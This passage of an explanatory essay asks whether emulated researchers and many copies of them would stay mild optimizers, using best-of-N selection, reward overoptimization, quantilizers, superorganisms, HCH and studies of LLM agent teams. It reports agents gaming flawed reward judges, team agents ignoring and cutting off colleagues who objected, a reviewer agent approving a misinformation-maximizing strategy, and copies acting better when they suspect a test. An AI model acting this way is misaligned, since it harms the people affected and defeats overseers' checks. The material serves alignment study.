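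Long hours do seem to have physical effects. *Operational drift*, a critique of research on mental restoration, describes work linking sustained, demanding thought to a buildup of glutamate, a signaling chemical, in the same part of the brain. It treats this as a real limit on function, unlike boredom, which it calls a lapse of motivation, and warns that laboratory tasks lasting five or ten minutes may produce only boredom. *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* found in three grip-force experiments that rest removes only part of the fatigue from physical effort, at least within a session.

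If fatigue is chemical, engineers emulating the chemist could leave that chemistry out of the model, or restart her from a rested backup, without changing her motives. If fatigue is a judgment that something else is now more worthwhile, removing it changes her psychology as well as her limits, because it takes away one of the ways she decides what to do. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary tiredness is a mixture of both.

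Boredom could make a researcher more or less mild. Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, note that people usually avoid mental effort, sometimes even giving up money and time to do so, but also become bored when they cannot engage their minds. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found that most participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, though some occasionally chose the harder one, especially when the reward increased. A bored chemist might drop the catalyst for another problem, which would keep her mild about catalysts, or she might look for a harder version of the same problem.

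### Standards that rise

So far the chemist's aspiration level has changed only when she recalculated it. Simon instead proposed what he called a vague principle, that aspirations rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they do not, so the consequences depend on what counts as easy.

In the exponential case, the chemist makes ten tries per project at c = 0.1, for a total cost of 1. When c falls to 0.0001, meeting her old standard costs only 0.001, and success comes to feel routine. If she raises her standard until a project costs as much as it used to, she ends up at r = 9.2 and 10,000 tries, which is optimal, without calculating anything. In the Pareto case, the same habit takes her from 100 tries to about 100,000, a thousandfold increase but still well short of the optimal 100 million. If she instead judges ease by the number of tries, she has no reason to raise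 her standard, because meeting it takes as many tries as before.

Simon also wrote that when people struggle to find a satisfactory option, they can lower their standards or consider a wider range of options. He thought that more persistent searchers rely more on widening the range. Fatigue and deadlines often lead people to settle for less. A researcher without them can be more persistent, and she will consider more unusual methods before she lowers her standard.

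Some of her lost aversion to effort may return as she gets used to her new condition. Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023), in *Worth the work?*, gave two macaques choices between rewards that required different amounts of physical effort. The animals' aversion to a given effort depended on the effort they had experienced before. If people judge mental effort in a similarly relative way, a chemist accustomed to easy work might start to mind small exertions that she once ignored. Two monkeys are limited evidence, but the result is a reason to doubt that her aversion would stay near zero.

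### Searching longer for the right thing

A chemist who became tireless would probably fail the first test of mildness more often than she does now. People treat effort as a reason to stop, and a standard that adjusts to how easy the work is can rise just as far as one she recalculates. She would still stop at a good-enough result if better ones meant little to her, or if she got bored or turned to other interests.

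That is not dangerous in itself. Suppose her score measures exactly what everyone wants from a catalyst, including that it is safe to make and use. She keeps the best candidate she has found, so further tries leave the result unchanged or improve it. The worst outcome is waste, which can be large when the tries use other people's resources. If each try also uses reactor time worth 0.1 to the laboratory, her 10,000 tries consume 1,000 units of it to raise the average result by about 7. A sound goal would include the reactor time, and a chemist with that goal would again stop after roughly ten tries.

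Her extra tries are harmless only if the score is right. If it is a flawed proxy, 10,000 tries give her a thousand times as many chances as ten to find a catalyst that only looks good.

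## Many copies and choosing the best result

Suppose a manager gives the same job to a thousand copies of the chemist and picks the best catalyst they find. Each copy keeps her old standard and stops after about ten tries, so the laboratory makes about 10,000 tries without any copy searching longer than the chemist does now. In the exponential case, the best of the thousand catalysts averages 9.8, nearly as good as the 10.2 that one chemist averages when she makes about 10,000 tries herself. Because the manager selects the best result, the laboratory fails the first test of mildness even though every copy passes it.

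### How much the choice adds

AI researchers call this procedure best-of-N. A system generates N independent results, and a judge scores them and picks the one with the highest score. Picking one result out of N takes log₂ N bits of information, so each doubling of the copies adds one bit. This comes to about 10 bits for 1,000 copies and 20 for a million.

Researchers often use a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much the distribution of winners differs from the distribution of ordinary results. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N nats for choosing the best of N results. For large N this is about 1.4 bits less than log₂ N, so the divergence for a choice among a million copies is at most about 18.5 bits.

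If the quality of results follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of N has these expected values:

| Copies (N) | Bits (log₂ N) | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.86 |

The first thousand copies raise the expected best result by 3.24 standard deviations, and the next 999,000 add only 1.62. Mass copying therefore improves results less than the headcount suggests, at least when quality is normally distributed. But a single chemist would get a result 4.86 standard deviations above average only about once in 1.7 million attempts. By choosing the best result, the manager ends up with an extreme option even though no chemist was looking for one.

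### When the score is a proxy

The manager sees scores, which may differ from what the laboratory really wants. In the simplest model, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the score is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Choosing a high score then favors lucky errors as well as good catalysts:

true gain = gain in score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error)).

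Suppose a manager picks the highest-scoring result from 1,000 copies, and the errors in the scores vary as much as the true values do. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the winner is expected to score 4.58 above average, but half of that is error, so its true value is only 2.29 above average. A manager who could see the true values would pick a result 3.24 above average.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) expresses the same result through the correlation between score and true value. The true gain is that correlation times the expected best of N. The correlation is 0.71 when true value and scoring error have equal variance, so the manager would need about 250,000 copies to match a perfect judge with 1,000. More copies always improve the winner in this model, even though its true value falls short of its score.

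Errors that are occasionally enormous can wipe out the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named the effect after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let V be the true value, X the error and V + X the score. Their theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means roughly that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them alone almost always accounts for it.
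- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average true value of results scoring above t approaches the average true value of all results as t rises. This is because a score above t becomes overwhelmingly more likely to come from an ordinary catalyst with an extreme error than from an excellent catalyst. The theorem is about a rising threshold, but adding copies has a similar effect because it raises the winning score.

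In a simpler example, the gain rises and then disappears. Suppose contamination gives one catalyst in 10,000 a huge reading, whatever its quality, and all other readings are exact. Testing more catalysts improves the choice until the batch includes a contaminated one. The contaminated catalyst then gets chosen, and it is on average no better than one picked at random.

| Copies | Chance of at least one contaminated reading | Average true value of the winner |
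|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

A manager with 1,000 copies would see good results and could reasonably conclude that 100,000 would do better.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that stronger selection raises the true value without limit if that value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it, with a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential. They tested two reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them, and found mostly light tails. However, light tails are not enough when errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the judge assesses very good and very bad results exactly but makes large errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. As selection gets stronger, the highest scores come almost entirely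 from that middle group, so the winner's true value ends up at most one standard deviation above average.

Something similar can happen when results are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. A few samples help, because the averages decide the contest, but with many samples the spread decides it and wrong answers win. For normal scores, the two sides draw level at roughly

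N* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the mean scores of right and wrong answers are one unit apart, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.25 respectively, N* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, N* is about 7. A small difference in how consistently the judge scores wrong answers can therefore determine whether a thousand copies help or hurt. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, so this harmful pattern is probably common with current reward models.

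### Measurements in language models

Best-of-N has made language models' answers worse in recent experiments, sometimes much worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated up to 512 answers per question with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and used a reward model to choose the best one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. On the harder BigBench-Hard tasks, it fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

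They then trained a second program to recognize typical answers and subtracted a penalty from the scores of unusual ones. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6 percent and ended at 81.1 percent. On BigBench-Hard, where the reward model was unreliable, they did best by ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer, which gave 22.1 percent at N = 512.

The result also depends on what the judge can check. Reddy M and Karmakar generated short computer programs at random and picked the best of N. When they chose by running the programs, average quality rose from 0.08 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 as N grew to 2,048. When they used a learned judge that looked only at surface features, quality peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.10. In a larger set of possible programs, quality under learned judges leveled off instead of collapsing.

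The same paper has evidence that a judge can overrate answers even when nobody is trying to fool it. Reddy M and Karmakar tried and failed to get a language model to write answers that would fool another model acting as judge. But when they searched honestly produced answers for ones that the judge overrated, they found gaps of 0.53 between score and true quality. The winning result from a thousand honest chemists could likewise be misleading.

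Better judges help, but each further improvement takes much more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger model, whose judgments they treated as the truth. They used the small models to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best true gain, across all numbers of candidates, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, a judge that has learned from 1,000 relevant comparisons would need about a trillion to double the gain. The number of candidates worth choosing among also grows only about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Past that point, a laboratory that adds copies without improving its judge mostly adds chances for the judge to pick a bad answer.

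The basic pattern has been known since 2022, when Gao and colleagues measured it with early GPT-3 models. They fitted a curve to results for N up to 1,000, in which true quality rises and then falls as the square root of the KL divergence increases. The curve correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. When a larger model generated the answers, selection improved them less but led to about as much over-optimization. Replacing the chemist with a more talented colleague might therefore not protect the laboratory from a flawed score.

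Theorists disagree about how bad best-of-N is. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of N times the judge's error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-N looks better when measured by how often its choice beats another answer in a direct comparison. It can still exploit a flawed judge under that measure, but they describe a variant that provably cannot.

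These experiments used learned judges, and most of the generating models were small. A chemistry laboratory can test the candidate it selects, which is closer to checking a program by running it than to scoring it with a reward model. But an experiment covers only what somebody thought to measure. For example, a catalyst may give an excellent yield for a month and release something toxic in the second year.

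### Quantilizers and a limit on harm

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is designed to limit selection. It chooses at random from the top fraction q of options from a trusted source, such as the plans a human would propose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, gives a bound on the harm. Choosing from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected harm of choosing at random from the whole source, and choosing from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times.

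The proof is short. A plan in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was, and a plan outside it drops out. No plan's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Expected harm is the sum, over all plans, of probability times harm, so

expected harm after selection ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source.

The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful, as long as harms are never negative and the source's expected harm is small.

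*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives that, for continuous scores, best-of-N multiplies a plan's probability by N × F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of ordinary results that score no higher than the plan. Since F is at most 1, no plan becomes more than N times as likely. The best of 1,000 therefore has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.001. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer does slightly better, averaging 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

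The multiplier also depends on where a bad plan ranks. If a bad plan scores higher than 99 percent of proposals, choosing the best of 100 makes it 37 times as likely to be selected as drawing a single proposal would. Choosing the best of 1,000 makes it about 23 times less likely, because another proposal nearly always scores higher. Heavy selection therefore removes many bad plans with mediocre scores and concentrates the risk in those with the very highest scores.

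Suppose the chemist proposes a disastrous plan one time in a million, and that such a plan outscores every harmless one. The highest-scoring of N proposals is then disastrous with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

| Proposals (N) | Chance that the winner is disastrous | Upper bound (N times the original risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
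| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. A laboratory that makes a million attempts to find a one-in-a-million proof is just as likely to produce a one-in-a-million disastrous plan. Generating the proposals is harmless by itself. If the manager picked one at random, the risk would still be one in a million, even though there is a 63 percent chance that the proposals include at least one disastrous plan.

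Nobody could confirm the one-in-a-million figure from the chemist's record. At one proposal a week, she would make about 2,000 proposals in a forty-year career. If one in 10,000 of her proposals were disastrous, she would still have an 82 percent chance of never proposing a disaster in that career, but the best of 1,000 of her proposals would be disastrous 9.5 percent of the time.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Repetition matters for any project with stages. If a manager chooses the best of 1,000 proposals at each of three stages, and a harm depends on the combination of choices, the guarantee only limits the increase in expected harm to a factor of 1,000³, or a billion.

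*When to use quantilization* adds that the guarantee assumes hidden effects can only be harmful. If they can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, any selection by score could discard actions with good hidden effects and keep those with bad ones, so only plain imitation of the trusted source is safe. The post mentions brain emulation as a form of imitation, with the drawback that it makes thinking faster but not better. By that standard, the safe policy is to run the copied chemist and use whatever she proposes, without choosing among her proposals.

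### Putting a careful person in charge of the choice

A human reviewer can reject the disastrous plan even though it has the top score. Suppose she reads the million proposals from the highest score down, has a 99 percent chance of catching each disastrous plan, and accepts the first proposal that looks sound. The chance that she accepts a disaster falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. She reads only about two proposals on average, so the safeguard adds very little work.

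The review has less effect on the multiplier. A single proposal that passed the same review would be disastrous one time in 100 million, so selection still makes disaster a million times more likely. The assumption that the review catches 99 percent of disastrous plans is also optimistic. Some disastrous plans get top scores because their flaws are hard to see, and a reviewer is likely to miss those flaws too.

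A reviewer's approval is less reliable on hard problems because fewer of the proposed solutions are sound. Suppose a reviewer approves every sound solution and 1 percent of unsound ones. If one solution in ten is sound, about 8 percent of the approved solutions are unsound. If only one in a thousand is sound, that share rises to about 91 percent, and generating more solutions doesn't change it.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had passed, and the share of false passes rose with the number of samples needed to find a pass. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem. A laboratory should therefore be most suspicious of a success that comes after a million failures, and people can look for the mistake better than current automated judges can. But people have limited time for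 checking, especially if the chemists run much faster than they do.

### Copies that repeat each other

The arithmetic so far assumes independent results. If the emulation program is deterministic and every copy gets the same input, all thousand chemists write the same report, and choosing the best of them adds nothing. AI agents show a weaker form of this. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), four runs of an agent on the same task usually all succeeded or all failed.

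Partial similarity between copies also removes most of the effect of choosing the best result. If results are normally distributed and each pair has correlation r, the best is expected to exceed the mean by √(1 − r) times as much as it would if the results were independent. At r = 0.9, the best of a thousand copies' results is about as good as the best from four independent researchers, and the best of a million is about as good as the best from ten.

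*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a related bound for cases where answers can repeat. If the source gives the winning answer with probability ε on each try, the estimate of KL divergence is log((1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε), which never exceeds log(1/ε). If the chemist would give the winning answer half the time, even a million copies add at most one bit of divergence.

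Repetition protects against selection but not against the chemist's own blind spots, because comparing identical proposals reveals nothing.

A manager who wants more from the copies has to introduce variety. The copies could read different papers, start from different hypotheses or run with a little random noise. Mild variety keeps them close to how the original chemist behaves on different days, so a million copies are less powerful than their number suggests. Stronger variety produces more unusual ideas, but it also makes the copies less like the chemist who was trusted. Both bounds are then multiples of the expected harm of the altered chemists, who have no track record to judge them by.

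### Dividing the work

Copies don't have to compete. A thousand chemists could each take a different part of a large project, and the laboratory could use all their results. It then gets more work done without selecting anything. Intermediate arrangements are possible too:

| What 1,000 copies do | Results used | Bits of selection per result | Upper limit on how much selection multiplies expected harm per result |
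|---|---|---|---|
| Each does a different part | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten attempt each of 100 parts, and the best attempt is kept | 100 | 3.3 | 10 |
| All attempt the same part, and the best attempt is kept | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

Rare mistakes can still happen when the copies divide the work. If each result has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, a project that uses a thousand results has about a 0.1 percent chance of including a disastrous one, the same risk as choosing the best of 1,000. But the divided project gets a thousand finished parts for that risk, while the competition gets only one. The divided project's mistakes are also chance errors, whereas choosing a winner favors results that fool the judge.

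The intermediate arrangement is mild only if any harm would come from individual parts rather than from their combination. A hundred small choices can multiply the probability of a dangerous combination far more than one choice among a thousand, as in the staged project. Someone therefore has to check the assembled result as well as its parts.

Most research mixes division of labor with competition, so the number of copies alone is a poor guide to how hard a laboratory optimizes. There is almost no selection when a million chemists each map a different reaction and publish all their findings, but there is quite strong selection when a hundred compete for one prize. Even a laboratory that uses every result can select among the chemists themselves, by making next year's copies from whoever scored best this year.

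## Copies working as one organization

A laboratory that creates next year's chemists by copying this year's top scorer is practicing a form of selective breeding. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would push emulations much further in this direction, until most belonged to superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. Such members would have few private reasons to stop working.

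### How the superorganism forms

Shulman's argument starts with how much people's productivity varies over an ordinary day. They work far better when rested and interested than when tired or bored, and they do no work while asleep. The operators of an emulation can save its state regularly, find the state from when it worked best, and start every short job from a copy of that state. When the job is done, they delete the copy and load a fresh one.

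Suppose the chemist sleeps or rests for 16 hours a day and averages half her peak output in the other eight. A day of computer time then yields four peak hours' worth of work. Running one fresh copy after another yields 24 hours' worth, or six times as much. Shulman expected a severalfold gain on any task that takes less than about an hour. For longer projects, the operators would let a copy learn the background first, then save it as a new starting point. If they started a new copy every hour, they would end 8,760 copies a year on each computer.

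Peak-state copying removes other reasons to stop working besides fatigue. A copy saved on the morning when the chemist was most fascinated by catalysts will be just as fascinated every time it runs. If it runs for only an hour, it also has no time to get bored, have dinner with friends or develop a second research interest.

The same freedom to copy and delete makes training more effective. Operators can teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. They can also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman thought most such alterations would leave the emulations impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Choosing the best of 1,000 copies in each of ten generations would apply about 100 bits of selection to the researcher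 herself. Unless operators also score restraint, these tests will favor copies that keep working after the original would have stopped.

This works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion, since copies of people who care mainly about their own survival would try to escape. Shulman thought some people already hold suitable views. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone with Parfit's view might regard the loss of an hour-old copy as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country.

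As long as emulations earn more than their hardware costs, their owners have a reason to make more of them, and the resulting competition drives wages down to the cost of hardware. At that point even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. A lineage that starts with 1 percent of the workforce and grows 10 percent faster than the rest in each round of copying makes up half the workforce after about 48 rounds, or after only three if it grows six times as fast.

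A country could outlaw the practice, but it might then fall behind one that allowed it, especially if economies double in size within weeks. Shulman also imagined a war in which the attacker wins but loses 90 percent of its population to retaliation. Individuals who care about themselves would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies.

As with Hanson's low-wage copies, the mix of people changes, but no individual's values do. Chemists who want free evenings and families can no longer pay for the computers they run on, so those who remain share a single aim and have no private lives to distract them from it.

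### Hanson's reply

Hanson, whose 1994 essay supplied much of the economics, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He agreed that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, though perhaps not by much, but argued that shared values are hard to achieve and maintain. Evolution and human institutions mostly produce them on small scales, so values are more unified in a brain than in a species, and in a firm than in a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may diverge.

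Hanson also thought that always going back to one central copy could greatly reduce innovation. Suppose three copies of the chemist spend a year studying catalysts, toxicology and reactor design, one each. There may be no easy way to merge them into one chemist who knows all three subjects. The laboratory can start every job from a generalist who is worse at each task than the specialist, or it can keep three separate lines of copies. Separate lines preserve the specialists' skills, but the specialists may come to disagree about what the laboratory should be doing.

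Hanson thought contracts, property and trade could provide most of the gains on Shulman's list. An emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. Farmers have long faced a similar risk, starvation if their land did not produce enough, without belonging to a superorganism. Such contracts would favor people who accept them peacefully, but Hanson thought this required much less selection than devotion to a group would.

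Hanson expected some coordination among copies. In a labor market for emulations, all the workers who do a certain range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained person, and they would find it a bit easier to agree on values. He later called such families of copies clans. He saw no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

Shared values do not guarantee unity, even within a clan. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that copies who all believe the individual comes first gain little from agreeing on that. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of rough notes, predicts deep loyalty within lineages but also lists defection among clones as a possible failure.

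Hanson's argument is stronger for whole civilizations, because Shulman's depends on values staying fixed while minds specialize and on competition turning small advantages into dominance. But a million copies of one chemist in one laboratory are already a clan, and both men expect copies to coordinate fairly well on that scale.

Their disagreement about motives matters more for mildness. A chemist working under contract has her own aims, so she may refuse an order, quit or report the laboratory. A member of a superorganism who did any of these things would be working against her own purpose. Contracts are therefore safer, but only if the copies have enough time and freedom to object, and a copy who has agreed to live for an hour has little of either.

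### What rivals and dissenters contribute

In ordinary science, self-interest limits how much effort any one goal receives. A laboratory head who wants everyone to work on the catalyst has to bargain with people who want promotions, their own projects and weekends off. Rivals also help expose mistakes, since a competitor who would gain from showing that the catalyst fails is likely to repeat the experiment more eagerly than a colleague who shares the credit.

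AI agents without interests of their own show much less variety than people do. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) studied 540 agents in a game about extracting a resource. In each of three model families, between 92 and 100 percent of the agents behaved as the same cooperative type, and there were no free riders. For 141 agents, heavy extraction was the only way to stay solvent and would have hurt nobody else, but none of them extracted the maximum, and 22 to 32 percent went broke. The agents may have looked mild only because they were following a familiar script about cooperation, whatever the payoffs were. If so, they would all go wrong in the same situations.

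Shared blind spots also limit what copies can learn from one another. Suppose each chemist misjudges one safety question in five. If five different chemists make independent errors, their majority is wrong 5.8 percent of the time. If the panel instead consists of copies of one chemist, and half of that chemist's mistakes come from blind spots shared by every copy, then all the copies are wrong together on one question in ten. Even a million copies would therefore reach a wrong majority at least 10 percent of the time.

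Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found a similar limit when small language models voted on answers to reasoning and knowledge questions. Adding identical agents beyond about four improved accuracy little, and 16 of them got 65.3 percent right. Two agents that differed in both model and assigned role got 67.7 percent. Assigning different roles to copies of one model, such as mathematician and logician, raised the best voting result only from 65.5 to 66.0 percent. Mixing three models raised it to 71.5 percent, and mixing both models and roles raised it to 76.9 percent. Having one of the chemist's copies act as a critic would therefore probably help much less than hiring a different person, although larger models might behave differently.

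Discussion does not reliably restore the missing variety. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) found that the efficient number of agents for free-text debate was one, regardless of how strongly their errors were correlated. The most structured form of communication supported five to ten agents. In *Beyond Alignment* (2026), groups of agents representing different cultures became less diverse in their values after one round of contact. They also fell further short of the diversity of human societies as the number of agents grew. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes aligned agents that settled into consensus and suppressed dissent.

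### Known motives and easier agreements

Uniformity has advantages. Shulman pointed out that operators could learn an emulation's loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. They could then save the emulation in that state, staff a whole organization with copies of it, and replace each copy before its values had time to drift.

Such tests could also detect risks too rare to show up in the chemist's own career. If she proposed a disaster one time in a million, the chance of seeing none in three million independent staged trials would be about 5 percent, so seeing none would be fairly good evidence of a lower rate. But that evidence would only apply to temptations like those in the tests, and a copy who suspected a test might behave better than usual.

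Superorganisms could also enforce agreements that ordinary countries cannot. Suppose two countries want to restrict a dangerous technology, but neither will admit inspectors who might carry its secrets home. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams with copies loyal to each side, running inside a program whose code everyone can read. Any member could raise the alarm, messages to the outside would be short and public, and regular resets would erase everything else the inspectors learned.

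Laboratories could use the same method to make less careful competitors pause for review. Shulman hoped that global coordination could prevent a race in which emulations adopt every alteration that raises output, whatever it does to their sanity or values. But the same methods could give a government one loyal observer for every resident, and he warned that this could make a totalitarian regime permanent.

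### A tree of careful people

These benefits depend on whether an organization of copies keeps the character of the person copied. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an idealized version of such an organization. A man named Hugh can question a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as a precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment. He also described versions that AI systems could approximate.

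The ideal tree of copies has no bottom. A finite version, in which everyone above the bottom level asks b questions and there are d levels below Hugh, contains

1 + b + b² + … + b^d

people. With ten questions each and six levels, that is 1,111,111 people. If each of them works for a day, together they do about 3,000 years of work.

The chemist might ask whether a catalyst is safe to manufacture. One copy would look into the fumes, another into the waste water and a third into the effects of heat, and each would divide its question further. No copy would work especially hard, and none would choose among competing answers. Each copy could easily pass all three tests of mildness.

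Critics doubt that the whole tree would pass them too. They draw on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. Similarly, a million decent people could carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their decency would not affect it. In one example, people who start out knowing only arithmetic must together invent an optimization method that depends on calculus. Each can learn algebra in a day before handing the work to a successor. If they succeed by passing along symbols they do not understand, they cannot tell whether the method serves a good or bad purpose.

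Christiano agreed that decent people can end up running a dangerous optimizer. He argued that the danger comes from specific optimization pressures, so a designer could start with weak, harmless members and look for ways to combine them that add no such pressure. This approach depends on whether people can divide hard problems into pieces that one person can handle without losing sight of what the pieces are for. He hoped that experiments on simple tasks would help settle that question.

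The critics worry less about a civilization of long-lived copies, who could learn calculus and follow the whole project, than about copies that each work for a day and then stop. Peak-state copying is even worse in this respect, because each copy lasts only an hour.

Conditions can also get lost between levels. Suppose the chemist asks for a catalyst that is safe to make, and each person who passes on part of the task leaves out that condition 5 percent of the time. After six levels, about 265,000 of the million people at the bottom work without it. A conscientious member can cause the opposite problem by caring too much about the wider world. An altruistic copy asked a minor question about catalysts might decide that finding a cure for cancer would be more useful.

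### Experiments with groups of AI instances

Nobody can yet build such a tree from copied people, but researchers can compare a group of instances of one AI model with a single instance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools and matched computing budgets. The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task:

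| Task | Best team structure compared with one agent | Worst team structure compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Agents can divide financial analysis well by studying different aspects of a company at once, but crafting is hard to divide. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item, while a team split these steps among three agents and used much of its budget on messages. Adding agents tended to make results worse when one agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

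A short discussion between copies can shift their moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models. Each model rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion among two or three copies. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help more people, such as pushing someone to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm.

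Groups of people also become more willing to accept such harm, but apparently for a different reason. According to one study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, people in groups give more weight to consequences but care no less about moral rules. The AI groups either cared less about the rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Similar behavior in copied people could therefore have different causes and need different remedies.

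*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. In ten, the groups acted as a consultancy writing proposals for clients, in scenarios based on real enforcement actions by US agencies. In the other two, they acted as a software team building a news recommender and a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

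With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancies scored 0.55 higher than a single agent on business and 0.48 lower on ethics, both on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22 percent of the ethics gap. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated the consultancies as less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

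The transcripts contain failures much like those that critics of HCH predicted. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed to the proposal without considering ethics. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation. The reviewing agent had already written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal.

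With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap nearly disappeared for the consultancy and the sepsis program but stayed the same for the news recommender. GPT-4.1 showed no overall gap, because its single agents also scored low on ethics.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by comparing one coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so no program could meet both goals.

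Teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a team on another.

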